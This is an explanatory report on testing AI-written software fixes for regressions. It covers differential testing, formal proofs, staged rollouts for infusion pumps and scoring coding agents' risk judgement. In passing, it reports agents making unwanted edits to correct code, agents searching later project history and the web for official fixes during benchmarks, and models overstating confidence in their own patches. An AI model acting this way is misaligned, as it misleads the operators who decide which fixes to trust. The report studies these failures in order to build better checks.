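A project's own tests are the easiest check to run, because they already exist. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed the checks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Running every available developer test showed that 68 of the patches (8%) were wrong. Many more were suspicious for reasons that no developer test covered.

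Large projects often have too many tests to run after each small change. Impact analysis works out which code a change can reach and which tests exercise that code, so engineers can run those tests first. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a tool that gives this information to AI agents working on Python programs:

1. The tool reads the source files and records which functions call each other and which files import each other.
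2. It links each test to the code it probably exercises, mostly by matching names, such as `test_dose.py` and `dose.py`.
3. It scores the tests that a change might affect. A test linked directly to the changed code scores about 0.97, one that reaches it through a chain of calls 0.66, and one that merely imports the changed file 0.49.
4. It writes the links to a text file. After editing `dose.py`, the agent searches the file for that name, runs the tests listed there and repairs anything it broke.

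Alonso and colleagues tried this on 100 bug-fixing tasks with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model. They also tried telling the model to write tests first, without giving it the map.

| Result | No map | Instructions only | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Empty patches | 14% | 25% | 26% |
| Previously passing tests that the patches broke | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
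| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The map reduced the share of broken tests by 70%, but it did not lower the share of patches that caused regressions, which was 26 of 86 without the map and 25 of 74 with it. Alonso and colleagues prefer to count broken tests, because a patch that breaks 322 tests is worse than one that breaks a single test.

That is reasonable, but two tasks account for almost all of the improvement. On one, the agent broke all 322 tests without the map and 12 with it. On the other, it broke all 80 without the map and submitted nothing with it. On the remaining tasks, the agent broke 160 tests without the map and 143 with it, or about 1.8% and 1.7% of the tests. The map may have prevented two large failures, but the experiment is weak evidence that it prevents ordinary regressions.

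The researchers also suggest that the agent submitted more empty patches because the map showed it the risks. This is doubtful, since instructions alone had nearly the same effect, as the middle column shows. In a second experiment, with 25 tasks and a different model and agent, the map reduced empty patches from 15 to 8 and increased solved tasks from 6 to 8.

### Several crashing inputs

The simplest test of a security fix is to rerun the proof of concept. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the crash must happen before the fix, stop with the fix, and return when engineers remove the fix. The last step rules out other reasons the crash might have stopped, such as a change to the test machine. All 23 patches in the trial passed, but a patch that blocked only the input used in the proof of concept would also pass.

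It is better to keep attacking a program after it has been repaired. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that attacks every patch it accepts. In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities, the system found another way to exploit the same flaw in 41% of runs. It then added each successful attack to its tests and repaired the program again. This raised the patches' score on a separate set of security tests from 0.781 to 0.847. Because the score was still not perfect, some flaws could probably still be exploited.

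More attacks give a better estimate of efficacy but reveal little about regressions. A pump that rejected every rate would resist all of them.

### Comparing old and new behaviour

A repaired program should usually behave as it did before on inputs that never caused trouble. Engineers can check this by running the original and repaired versions on the same inputs and comparing the results, which is called differential testing.

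AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in 2025, is an early test for AI-written fixes and contains 136 flaws in C and C++ programs. A patch must first build and stop the original crash. It then goes through ten minutes of fuzzing and is finally compared with the developers' own fix. This last step pauses both fixed versions of the program just after the repaired code has run and checks whether their variables and return values match.

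Meta tested several models on 113 of the simpler flaws. Their patches stopped the crash for about 60% of the flaws but passed every check for only 5% to 11%. Those models are now old, so the figures are more useful for judging the checks than for judging AI. Security experts reviewed 44 patches that had passed the fuzzing and accepted only 5. The comparison passed those 5 and rejected 32 of the bad patches, but it also passed the other 7. One weakness was that it treated two programs as equivalent if the analysis of both ran out of time.

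A manufacturer repairing a new flaw has no correct fix to compare its patch against, so *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) compares the patched program with the old, vulnerable one. In one example, the smart card software OpenSC converted a file's name into a number and used it as a position in a list, so a number past the end caused a crash. One incorrect patch had a condition the wrong way round and rejected every name that converted successfully. The patch stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, but OpenSC could no longer create the files. Running both versions on any valid name would reveal the problem, because only the old one would create the file.

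To measure how well this works, Sarker and Lahiri made 251 incorrect patches by altering details of developers' fixes, and mixed them with 134 correct ones. Running the patched programs on harmless inputs and looking for crashes caught 6% of the incorrect patches. Comparing the patched programs with the old ones caught 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct patches. For that comparison, an AI model read each patch and suggested inputs likely to expose a change. When the inputs were instead simple alterations of the crashing one, the comparison caught only 10%.

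Some false alarms occur because a good fix deliberately changes harmless behaviour. For example, one OpenSC repair also made the program stop after an error it had previously ignored. In the audit of 877 patches, differential tests flagged 260, including 215 that the developer tests had missed. Reviewers examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because it was unclear what the program should have done.

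Even with its false alarms, a comparison could save reviewers a lot of work. If 70 of 1,000 pump fixes contained a regression and the check performed as it did in the DeepDiff experiment, it would flag about 45 bad fixes and 167 good ones. The five reviewers in the earlier example, who have time for 400 fixes a month, could examine all 212. They would still miss the 25 bad fixes that the check did not flag, and real mistakes may be harder to detect than the artificial ones in the experiment.

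### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is good at finding regressions that crash a program. *Raise or Check?* (2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues studied 23,000 bugs discovered by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and found that recent changes had caused 77% of them. This figure doesn't show how often a change causes a regression.

To fuzz part of a program, developers write a harness, a small piece of code that feeds generated inputs to that part. Fuzzing can't test code that no harness reaches. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) notes that projects that fuzz each new change typically do so for only about ten minutes. Mozilla developers interviewed for *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022) called fuzzing very effective against regressions but ran it periodically, not on every fix.

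In Meta's expert review, 39 of the 44 patches that survived ten minutes of fuzzing were wrong, so passing a short run is weak evidence that a patch is correct. Fuzzing normally looks for crashes, but a pump can calculate the wrong dose without crashing. Engineers can partly solve this by giving the fuzzer a rule to check, such as that the hours left multiplied by the rate must equal the volume. The bad guard would break that rule as soon as the fuzzer tried 0.5.

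### Proving that other behaviour is unchanged

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, while a formal proof can cover all of them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VERIBIN*, built a tool that compares the compiled versions of a program before and after a patch. It treats the inputs as unknowns, works out which conditions lead to each path through the changed functions, and tries to prove two things:

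- The new version accepts no input that the old version rejected.
- For every input the new version accepts, it returns the same value, writes the same data to shared memory and makes the same function calls as the old version.

The tool could analyse 86 of 125 patches. Most of the others exceeded a limit of eight hours or 100 GB of memory. It judged 93% of the 86 correctly and approved none of the 54 patches that broke the rules. With a sample that small, its true rate of approving such patches could still be as high as about 5%.

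Only 32 of the 86 patches strictly met the conditions. Another 18 met them if an analyst accepted harmless differences, such as an extra call that logs an event. An engineer therefore can't reject every fix that fails the proof.

The bad pump guard would probably pass because it meets both conditions. It accepts fewer rates than the old code and gives the same answer for those it still accepts. Wu and colleagues chose these conditions because many security fixes work by rejecting dangerous inputs. They suit a program in which every newly rejected input is an attack, but a pump needs a third condition, that the fixed code still accepts every valid dose.

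#### DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme

*Minimal Binary Patching for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) explains that rebuilding car or aircraft software after a minor edit to the source code can cause widespread differences in the compiled program, which complicates regression testing. An owner of old equipment may not have the source code or know how the manufacturer compiled it.

DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme, with a budget of $50 million according to the University of Michigan's *$1.8M DARPA project aims to protect cars, trucks and spacecraft from hackers* (2020), developed tools for these cases. An engineer using them works in four steps:

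1. Translate the relevant part of the compiled program into something readable.
2. Write a fix, or adapt one from similar source code.
3. Insert it into the compiled program while changing as few instructions as possible.
4. Compare the old and new programs and try to prove that they behave the same outside the repair.

If the programs still differ, PATE, a tool from the company Galois, can show the conditions under which they do. An engineer then decides whether the difference is intended.

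*New kinds of tools for maintaining and sustaining software and firmware* (Bratus, 2025) describes tests of increasing difficulty, first on small development boards, then on an engine controller, and finally on a truck or a testbed of networked truck parts. Patches made with one of the tools changed only four instructions on average. At a 2023 event at Colorado State University, researchers used a micropatch to stop an attack on an engine's software (Shortridge, *Assured Micropatching Hackathon*).

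These demonstrations show that engineers can repair a real engine controller this way, but the claimed time saving is less certain. DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) states that the proofs reduce testing and deployment time from months to days. Draper, which built one of the tools, wrote more cautiously in *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities* that the time "should be reduced" by that much. Neither source gives measured times for a set of patches, and a regulator might still require the usual tests.

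Formal methods also demand expertise and a large initial investment, as DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) acknowledges. Dividing software into isolated compartments can reduce how much of it has to be proved correct. In an earlier DARPA project, friendly attackers who had access to a helicopter's camera software could not reach the helicopter's other systems. The same barriers should limit what a bad fix to the camera software can break.

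### Real hardware and independent review

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller to a simulator that imitates the rest of the machine. The simulator might send an engine controller simulated readings of speed and temperature, then record how the controller responds. This can reveal timing faults that a test on an ordinary computer would miss. For example, an extra safety check may take only a fraction of a millisecond but make a brake controller miss its deadline.

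*Patchlings* (2026) addresses this problem for fixes to running car controllers. It calculates the longest time the software could take to run and builds timing buffers into the program before anyone needs a patch. Hardware tests can also include failed installations, but they cover only the conditions engineers think to simulate.

An independent reviewer can question the purpose of a fix as well as its code. A neonatal nurse who can't read Python might see immediately that a pump must accept 0.5 ml per hour. For AI reviews, Cloudflare recommends a different model from the one that did the original work, since a single model tends to examine code the same way each time. This is sensible but offers limited protection, because AI models were poor judges of finished changes in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

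### Staged rollout

Some regressions will appear only in real use, however good the tests are. A staged rollout limits how many units these regressions reach. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

In the 30-day example, suppose the hospital first installs a fix on 5% of its pumps for three days, and this pilot catches 80% of regressions. If the pilot catches a regression, the hospital withdraws the fix. Otherwise, it installs the fix on the remaining pumps on the fourth day.

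```text
Protection kept       = 5% × 30/30 + 95% × 27/30 = 90.5%
Regression harm left  = 20% × 100% + 80% × 5%    = 24%

Well-tested fix (7% chance of a regression, so 5.6% chance of withdrawal)
  benefit = 9 × 0.905 × (1 - 0.056)  = 7.69
  cost    = 8.26 × 0.24              = 1.98
  net     = about +5.7, compared with +0.74 without a pilot

Weaker fix (20% chance of a regression, so 16% chance of withdrawal)
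  benefit = 6 × 0.905 × (1 - 0.16)   = 4.56
  cost    = 23.6 × 0.24              = 5.66
  net     = about -1.1, compared with -17.6 without a pilot
```

This assumes that the harm from a regression is proportional to the number of pumps, that the risk of attack is constant over the month, and that a withdrawn fix brings no benefit. It also assumes that the pilot is equally likely to catch serious and minor regressions.

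The well-tested fix, barely worth installing before, is now clearly worthwhile. Its total expected loss falls from 9.26 units to about 4.3, slightly less than the 5 units from isolating the pumps. The weaker fix is still a bad choice, though only by a small margin.

The assumption that the pilot catches 80% of regressions matters most, and that figure is invented. If the pilot caught less than about 12%, the hospital would do better to install the well-tested fix everywhere at once. If it caught more than about 85%, even the weaker fix would be worthwhile.

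#### Stopping rules

A stopping rule states what will halt the rollout. The hospital should write it before the pilot begins, because staff who are under pressure to finish may otherwise explain away a bad sign. For the pumps, the rule might be:

- Stop immediately if any pump delivers a wrong dose or fails to restart.
- Pause if the updated pumps raise noticeably more alarms than similar pumps on the old software.
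- Continue only after three days in which the updated pumps have delivered real infusions, including some at neonatal rates.

The last condition prevents the hospital from mistaking a lack of use for success, because ten updated pumps left in a cupboard will not report any faults.

Whether a minor regression justifies stopping depends on the risk of attack. Suppose the pilot reveals a regression that would cause 20 units of harm across the whole hospital. If the chance of harm from an attack within 30 days is 1%, updating the other 95% of pumps would add 19 units of harm and prevent about 7.7 units of attack losses, so the hospital should stop. If that chance were above about 2.5%, continuing would be better, and the hospital could accept the minor fault until the manufacturer corrected it.

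When software installs fixes automatically, it also needs to enforce the stopping rule automatically. If stopping requires a meeting on Monday, an installer that reaches every pump on Saturday will have finished before anyone decides whether to stop it.

#### Rollback

Rollback needs its own test, because the old software may not work with data that the new version has written. One of the earlier pump fixes stored rates in tenths of a millilitre, so it saved 5 ml per hour as 50. If the hospital restored the old version and the saved settings remained, the pump would read the 50 as 50 ml per hour and deliver ten times the intended dose. To catch this, engineers have to install the fix, use the pump, restore the old version and check the settings.

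The device must also be able to start the old version after a failure. One way is to keep both versions in separate areas of memory, along with a small program that the update never changes. If the new version does not start properly, this program switches back to the old one. The operator also needs an earlier version that is safe and approved, as Airbus had for the A320.

### How many units a pilot needs

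A pilot can catch a fault only if the fault appears on a pilot unit. Suppose a fault has a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing on each pump during the pilot, independently of the others. The chance of seeing it at least once on `n` pumps is `1 - 0.999^n`.

| Pumps in the pilot | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,609 | 80% |
| 2,995 | 95% |

Dividing 3 by the chance of the fault gives roughly the number of pumps needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault that affects 1 pump in 1,000, that is 3,000 pumps. If the pilot uses 5% of the fleet, the fleet must have about 60,000 pumps. A hospital with 200 pumps would have 10 in its pilot and almost certainly miss the fault.

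Even 3,000 pumps may not be enough if the fault looks like an ordinary problem. If those pumps normally produced 30 unexplained alarms in three days, the new fault would add about three. The total often varies by more than that between periods, so staff would need another clue, such as an unusual error code.

### When staging fails

Rare triggers are the hardest problem for a pilot release. Airbus suspected solar radiation in the JetBlue incident, and a three-day trial on a few aircraft might not have encountered any strong radiation. Installing the fix on more aircraft makes an encounter more likely, but it also puts more passengers at risk. When engineers know about a trigger, they can simulate it in a laboratory, for example by changing bits in a computer's memory.

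A small fleet has too few units to reveal even fairly common faults. If a manufacturer coordinated the pilot across 300 hospitals with ten pumps each, it would have 3,000 pumps and a much wider range of patients. The hospitals would have to report faults quickly and in the same way. Machines that exist in only a few copies, such as some power-station controllers, can't be pooled like this, so their owners have to rely more on proof and hardware tests.

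Some faults appear only after a pilot has ended. A pump that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number runs out of values after 49.7 days. If a fix mishandles that moment, every pump will pass a three-day pilot, and pumps that restarted together after the update will fail together seven weeks later. Engineers can catch this fault by setting the counter close to its limit, but only if they anticipate it. Spreading the installation over several weeks would at least prevent all the pumps from failing on the same day.

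A pilot also does little to protect the pilot units themselves if they cannot roll back. Some old devices can store only one version of their software, and spacecraft may have only a short time to receive an update. Aerospace Village (2023) warns that a failed update in space can cause system errors. Operators cannot send a technician to restart a satellite, so they should test the complete update on an identical unit on the ground.

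Finally, attackers may strike while the operator waits, because releasing a fix for the pilot can reveal the flaw while 95% of the pumps are still vulnerable. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* puts the average time to exploitation at about five days, while VulnCheck reports a much longer median of 80 days. Even five days would leave time for a three-day pilot, but there may be no time at all if attackers already have a working method.

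In the example, the pilot is still the better choice unless the 30-day chance of harm is above about 4.8%. If the chance stays at 1% but attacks cluster at the start, immediate installation would be better only if at least about 72% of the month's danger fell in the first three days. The hospital can reduce the danger further by isolating the pumps that are waiting for the fix. Over three days, isolation would prevent about 0.76 units of attack losses and add about 0.29 units of work for the nurses.

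## Measuring whether an agent judges regression risk well

An operator needs evidence that an AI agent can tell safe fixes from dangerous ones before letting it decide when to install them. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) explains that most benchmarks for coding agents run a fixed set of tests on the agent's patch to decide whether the agent has completed the task. The results don't show whether the agent could tell which of its patches were bad.

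Two hypothetical agents each write 1,000 fixes. Agent A writes 900 good ones and applies everything, so 10% of the fixes it applies are bad. Agent B writes only 800 good ones, but it recognises 180 of its 200 bad fixes and holds them back. It applies 820 fixes, of which 20 (2.4%) are bad. B would be safer for a hospital to use, even though A would rank first on a benchmark that counts good fixes.

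Agents also need to recognise when there is nothing to fix, and they often fail to. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked agents to resolve issues in code that was already correct, and the agents made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. But when an earlier fix had only partly worked, agents prompted to hold back often left the code broken.

### Replaying past decisions

A more direct test of judgement would take old fixes whose outcomes are known and ask the agent to decide about them again:

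1. Pick a past fix and a date on which an operator had to decide whether to install it.
2. Rebuild what the operator could have known that day, including the old code, the proposed change, test results, reports of attacks and a description of the equipment.
3. Ask the agent for the probability that the fix will cause a regression, and for one of the four choices: apply it now, test or stage it first, mitigate and wait, or leave the defect alone.
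4. Compare the answers with what happened.

The agent must be asked a question with a definite yes or no answer, such as "Will this fix cause a serious regression on these pumps within 180 days?", because its answer to a vague question like "Is this fix risky?" can't be scored.

The cases need to include fixes that an operator should refuse, such as the pump guard that rejected 0.5 ml per hour, and defects best left alone, such as Adams's faults that appear once in 5,000 years. They also need to include fixes that an operator should have installed immediately, because otherwise an agent that refused every fix would score well.

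Matched pairs also help. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to review finished code, and paired each wrong implementation with a correct one by the same agent for the same request. A reviewer can't do well on such pairs just by guessing that hard requests fail more often. The models correctly separated only 4% to 19% of the pairs.

It is hard to find out whether a fix causes a regression. If an operator refused the fix, researchers would have to run it on a simulator or spare equipment to see how it behaves. An installed fix may have caused a regression that nobody has found, so a fix installed last week can't yet count as a success.

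Bad fixes are also rare, so researchers will want to include a higher share of them in a test than an operator would normally see. This distorts the scores unless the researchers reweight the results. If a test contains 100 bad fixes and 100 good ones, but only 5% of fixes are bad in practice, each good fix should count 19 times as much as each bad one. Without this weighting, an agent that correctly expected a 5% regression rate would appear very overconfident.

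### Keeping the answers out of the test

An agent can do well in a replay by remembering that the developers later withdrew the change. This is easier than remembering the code of a fix, as it would have to in a patch-writing benchmark. The withdrawal might be mentioned in a changelog or a news story, so famous cases such as the CrowdStrike update are almost useless for this test.

Cuadron and Gupta found that three Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of the sampled changes from memory, almost word for word. The models were not measurably better at working on the projects they had memorised, but the margins of error were 12 to 18 percentage points, so memory could still have helped. It might help more in a replay, because an agent that remembers a change went wrong doesn't have to judge its risk.

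The project's own files can also reveal the answer. A later commit to the Linux kernel may carry a "Fixes:" tag that names the change the agent is judging. Researchers should delete everything after the decision date and block web access, since Le and colleagues found agents using both later project history and the web to find official fixes. They could also show the agent only a fix's name and date, without the code. If its predictions were still better than chance, it would probably be remembering what happened.

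The best protection against a model having seen the outcomes in training is to test it on fixes made after its training data ends, but this conflicts with the need to wait for regressions to appear. If the training data ends in June and researchers test the model in December, they have six months of fixes, and the most recent ones haven't had time to show regressions. Researchers could instead have the agent record predictions about new fixes and score them a year later. The model can't have seen those outcomes, but the operator may have replaced it by then.

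### Scoring the probabilities

Suppose an agent has judged 1,000 past fixes, 50 of which caused a regression:

| Stated risk | Fixes | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 |
| 3% | 300 | 9 |
| 8% | 150 | 12 |
| 48% | 50 | 24 |

This agent is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, of the 150 fixes it gave an 8% chance of going wrong, 12 did, or 8%. Researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error, which is zero here. They calculate it by grouping the predictions, finding the gap between the stated and observed rates in each group, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for larger groups.

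An agent that assigned a 5% risk to every fix would also have an error of zero, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between fixes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point and describes AUROC, a ranking measure that avoids the problem. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad fix received a higher risk than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. The agent in the table scores 0.84, and the one that always says 5% scores 0.5, the same as guessing. But AUROC, like the ranking figure published for EPSS, ignores the size of the probabilities.

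The Brier score combines calibration and ranking in one number, and a lower score is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a regression and 0 otherwise.

```text
Always says 5%:      0.05 × (1 - 0.05)² + 0.95 × (0 - 0.05)²  =  0.0475
Always says 0%:      0.05 × (1 - 0)²    + 0.95 × (0 - 0)²     =  0.05
Agent in the table:                                              0.0372
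```

When harm is rare, an agent that always predicts zero risk gets almost as good a Brier score as one that predicts the true rate. The difference between their scores is the square of the rate, so it shrinks very quickly as the harm becomes rarer. For the pump fix's serious regressions, which had a rate of 0.7%, the difference is about 0.00005. Yet those regressions accounted for 7 of the 8.26 units of expected cost. A company that chose between agents by Brier score alone could easily pick one that ignores the worst outcomes.

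A logarithmic score would solve this problem because it gives an infinite penalty to an agent that says 0% and is wrong, but then one case can decide the whole result.

### Risk and coverage

An agent abstains when it declines to apply a fix or passes the decision to a person. Coverage is the share of fixes it does apply. If the agent in the table applies the fixes with the lowest stated risk first, the failure rate depends on where it stops:

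| Fixes the agent applies | Coverage | Regressions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 50 | 5.0% |
| Stated risk of 8% or less | 95% | 26 | 2.7% |
| Stated risk of 3% or less | 80% | 14 | 1.8% |
| Stated risk of 1% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% |

Holding back the riskiest 5% of fixes nearly halves the failure rate. After that, each further improvement requires holding back more fixes. Getting from 1.8% to 1.0% means holding back another 300, of which 291 were fine. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) warns that, for code models in general, overly cautious scores can send many correct predictions to people without improving the decisions. Security flaws also stay open while people review the fixes.

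*Abstain and Validate* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model predicted which bugs an automated repair system was likely to fix, and the system skipped the rest. With 20 attempts per bug, the system fixed 27.01% of all 174 bugs and 44.74% of those that remained after filtering. These percentages would fit 47 fixes among 174 bugs without the filter and 34 among 76 with it, in which case the filter would have removed 13 bugs that the system could have fixed. The experiment did not measure whether the fixes caused regressions.

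### Scoring the choice

An agent can state sensible probabilities and still make a bad choice, for example by installing a fix immediately when isolation would be safer. To measure this, researchers can set the losses for every option in advance and calculate how much greater the expected loss is for the agent's choice than for the best one. The table applies the infusion pump numbers from earlier sections to four decisions. Each figure is the expected loss over 30 days, and the option with the lowest figure in each row is the best choice.

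| Decision | Apply now | Pilot first | Isolate and wait | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested fix, 1% chance of harm from an attack | 9.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Weaker fix, 1% chance of harm from an attack | 27.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Well-tested fix, 10% chance of harm from an attack | 18.3 | 25.1 | 23.0 | 100.0 |
| Well-tested fix for an ordinary bug that appears once in 5,000 years | 8.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.02 |

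On these four cases, an agent that always applied the fix would lose an average of 9.0 units more than the best choice. Always running a pilot would lose 3.7 more, and always isolating the pumps 2.1 more. An agent therefore has to average an excess loss below 2.1 to show any judgement, and a published result should include simple fixed policies like these for comparison.

The researchers need to set the penalties before the test, because a vendor could otherwise choose penalties that suit its own agent. They should score each choice by its expected penalty, estimated from large groups of similar fixes, rather than only by what happened next. If each of 200 decisions has a 0.7% chance of causing a serious regression, only one or two are likely to cause one. Each serious regression carries a penalty of 1,000 units, so one unlucky fix could make a careful agent look worse than a reckless one.

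Even then, history shows the result of only one choice. If a hospital isolated its pumps, its records don't show whether the fix would have broken them, or whether an attacker would otherwise have reached them. Researchers have to estimate the harm the other three options would have caused, and any errors in those estimates carry over into the score.

### Experiments on agents' confidence

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to part of this test in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, then asked the same models how likely each patch was to be correct.

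| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC before seeing a patch | AUROC after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident. They ranked the tasks slightly better before seeing a patch than after, perhaps because a plausible patch reassured them. With 100 tasks, the differences are too small to be sure about, though they went the same way for every model.

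Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs improved its calibration. In one task, a patch added a book identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the result and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail. Across all tasks, this prompt lowered Claude's expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 and GPT's from 0.42 to 0.30, at a little over twice the cost per patch.

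For GPT, however, the prompt lowered confidence about equally for good and bad patches. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates did far better, cutting the error to 0.01 without any bug hunting. But this correction doesn't improve the ranking of patches, so an operator could get well-calibrated probabilities and still have little idea which patches to reject.

Checking the agents' confidence while they worked was no more useful. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell by similar amounts whether the task succeeded or failed.

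Although newer models are better programmers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in the autumn of 2026, also did little better than chance at judging finished code in Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment. The reviewing agents could read the code but not run it, which may have made their judgement look worse than it would be in practice. However, running their own tests doesn't seem to help agents much, since Cuadron and Gupta found that such tests barely lowered the chance of an unnoticed mistake.

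Researchers are also trying to estimate an agent's chance of success without asking the agent. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes ways to calculate this from the model's internal activity while it works. This could help if calculations from that activity are more accurate than the agent's own estimates.

These experiments mostly concern whether a patch works, not whether it breaks something else. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes a similar gap, since most earlier work tested models' confidence that code functions correctly, not that it is secure. None of the experiments described here tested an agent's judgement about fixes to aircraft, medical devices, cars or grid equipment.

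### Predicting risky changes at large companies

Meta already uses a model, Diff Risk Score, to rank every proposed software change by how likely it is to cause a production incident, a serious failure in a live service. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that would cause an incident.

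If 10 of 10,000 changes would cause incidents (an invented rate), the company would flag 1,000 changes, 6 of them harmful. The other 9,000 would include 4 harmful ones. A flagged change would be more than ten times as risky as an unflagged one, but 99.4% of the flagged changes would still be harmless. The score is therefore useful for deciding where to spend reviewers' time, but it is a poor reason to reject a change outright.

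Meta uses the score in a system called RADAR, which approves some changes without human review. A typical AI-written change has to pass three checks:

- Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as anything that affects financial reporting.
- The risk score must be low enough. Most AI tools can submit only changes among the safest 20%, while those with a good record can use the safest 50%.
- An AI reviewer must find only safe kinds of change, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

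Meta's RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. These changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. But RADAR deliberately selects easy changes, such as the removal of unused code, so these ratios don't show that automatic review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the ratios are not causal estimates. Meta could get a causal estimate by randomly sending some of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

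The risk score also has a weakness for safety-critical use, because it is a rank, not a probability. The safest half of a set of changes may still be too dangerous for an insulin pump. To use such a score in the decision rule, a manufacturer would first have to work out how often changes at each rank cause a regression in its own equipment.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) tested a similar predictor at Amazon Prime Video, which wanted an alternative to blocking all changes during live events. On average across the company's own data and a public data set, the best model caught 83% of risky changes and had an F-score of 0.81, which implies that about 79% of its alarms were correct. The complexity of the changed code predicted risk much better than the number of lines added or deleted. A short change to complicated code may therefore be riskier than a long,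 simple one, which is a reason to be careful with the size effect in the telephone-switch data.

A smaller share of the model's alarms would be correct where risky changes are rare. If half the changes in the test had been risky, the model would have wrongly flagged about 22% of the safe ones. At the same error rates, if only 5% of changes were risky, about five in six alarms would be false.

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) reports that an unnamed large technology company has also moved from complete code freezes towards risk management. The company traces outages to individual changes whenever it can. Few hospitals or utilities keep such records, and without them nobody can build or check a predictor of risky changes.

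### How many clean fixes are enough

The harms that matter most in safety-critical systems are also the hardest to measure. The arithmetic for sizing a pilot also works in reverse. If an agent has approved `n` independent fixes and none caused a serious regression, the 95% upper bound on the true rate `x` is the value that would make such a record only 5% likely:

```text
(1 - x)^n = 0.05     so     x ≈ 3 / n
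```

| Clean fixes | Highest rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 approved fixes cause a serious regression, a manufacturer needs about 30,000 fixes without one. At 1,000 fixes a month, that takes two and a half years. If one fix does cause a serious regression, the manufacturer needs about 47,000 fixes in total.

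The same limit applies to the agent's probabilities. If it assigns a 0.01% risk to each of 500 fixes and none of them fail, we can conclude only that the true failure rate is probably below 0.6%. An agent whose estimates were 50 times too low could produce the same record.

The calculation also assumes that the fixes are independent and that somebody would have noticed a regression. RADAR lets some well-behaved tools make up to 2,000 changes a day, so one could accumulate 120,000 clean changes during RADAR's 60-day check of its history. Under those assumptions, that record would support a regression rate below 1 in 40,000. But if the changes are nearly identical, they are closer to one test repeated many times, and are weak evidence of how the tool would handle something different.

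Manufacturers can learn faster by counting minor regressions too. In the pump example, 7% of well-tested fixes caused some regression and one regression in ten was serious. Estimating those two figures separately takes far fewer fixes than waiting for many serious regressions. But an agent could learn to avoid minor regressions while still causing serious ones.

### Confidence after a change

A record of good fixes is some evidence about the agent, but an operator also wants to know whether the equipment is still reliable after the latest fix. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that "the potential increase in unreliability due to a bad fix is unbounded". A fix removes at most one defect, perhaps one that caused a failure every ten years, but a bad fix could introduce a fault that causes a failure every day.

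They concluded that the only way to regain confidence seems to be to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Someone who knows nothing else about a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure can give it only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. Some aircraft systems need a typical time to failure of roughly a billion hours, which would take a billion hours of running to demonstrate.

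An operator usually has other knowledge, because the previous version may have worked well for years. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, note that the standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They think this can reasonably be called too strict, since a small change rarely ruins a good system. But it is hard to work out how much of the old record still counts as evidence for the new version.

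In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated this for equipment such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails no more than 1 in 1,000 times it is needed. The table shows the worst average failure rate for the new version that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. The figure for 99% confidence without tests comes from applying their formula.

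| Clean tests of the new version | If 90% sure it is no worse | If 99% sure it is no worse |
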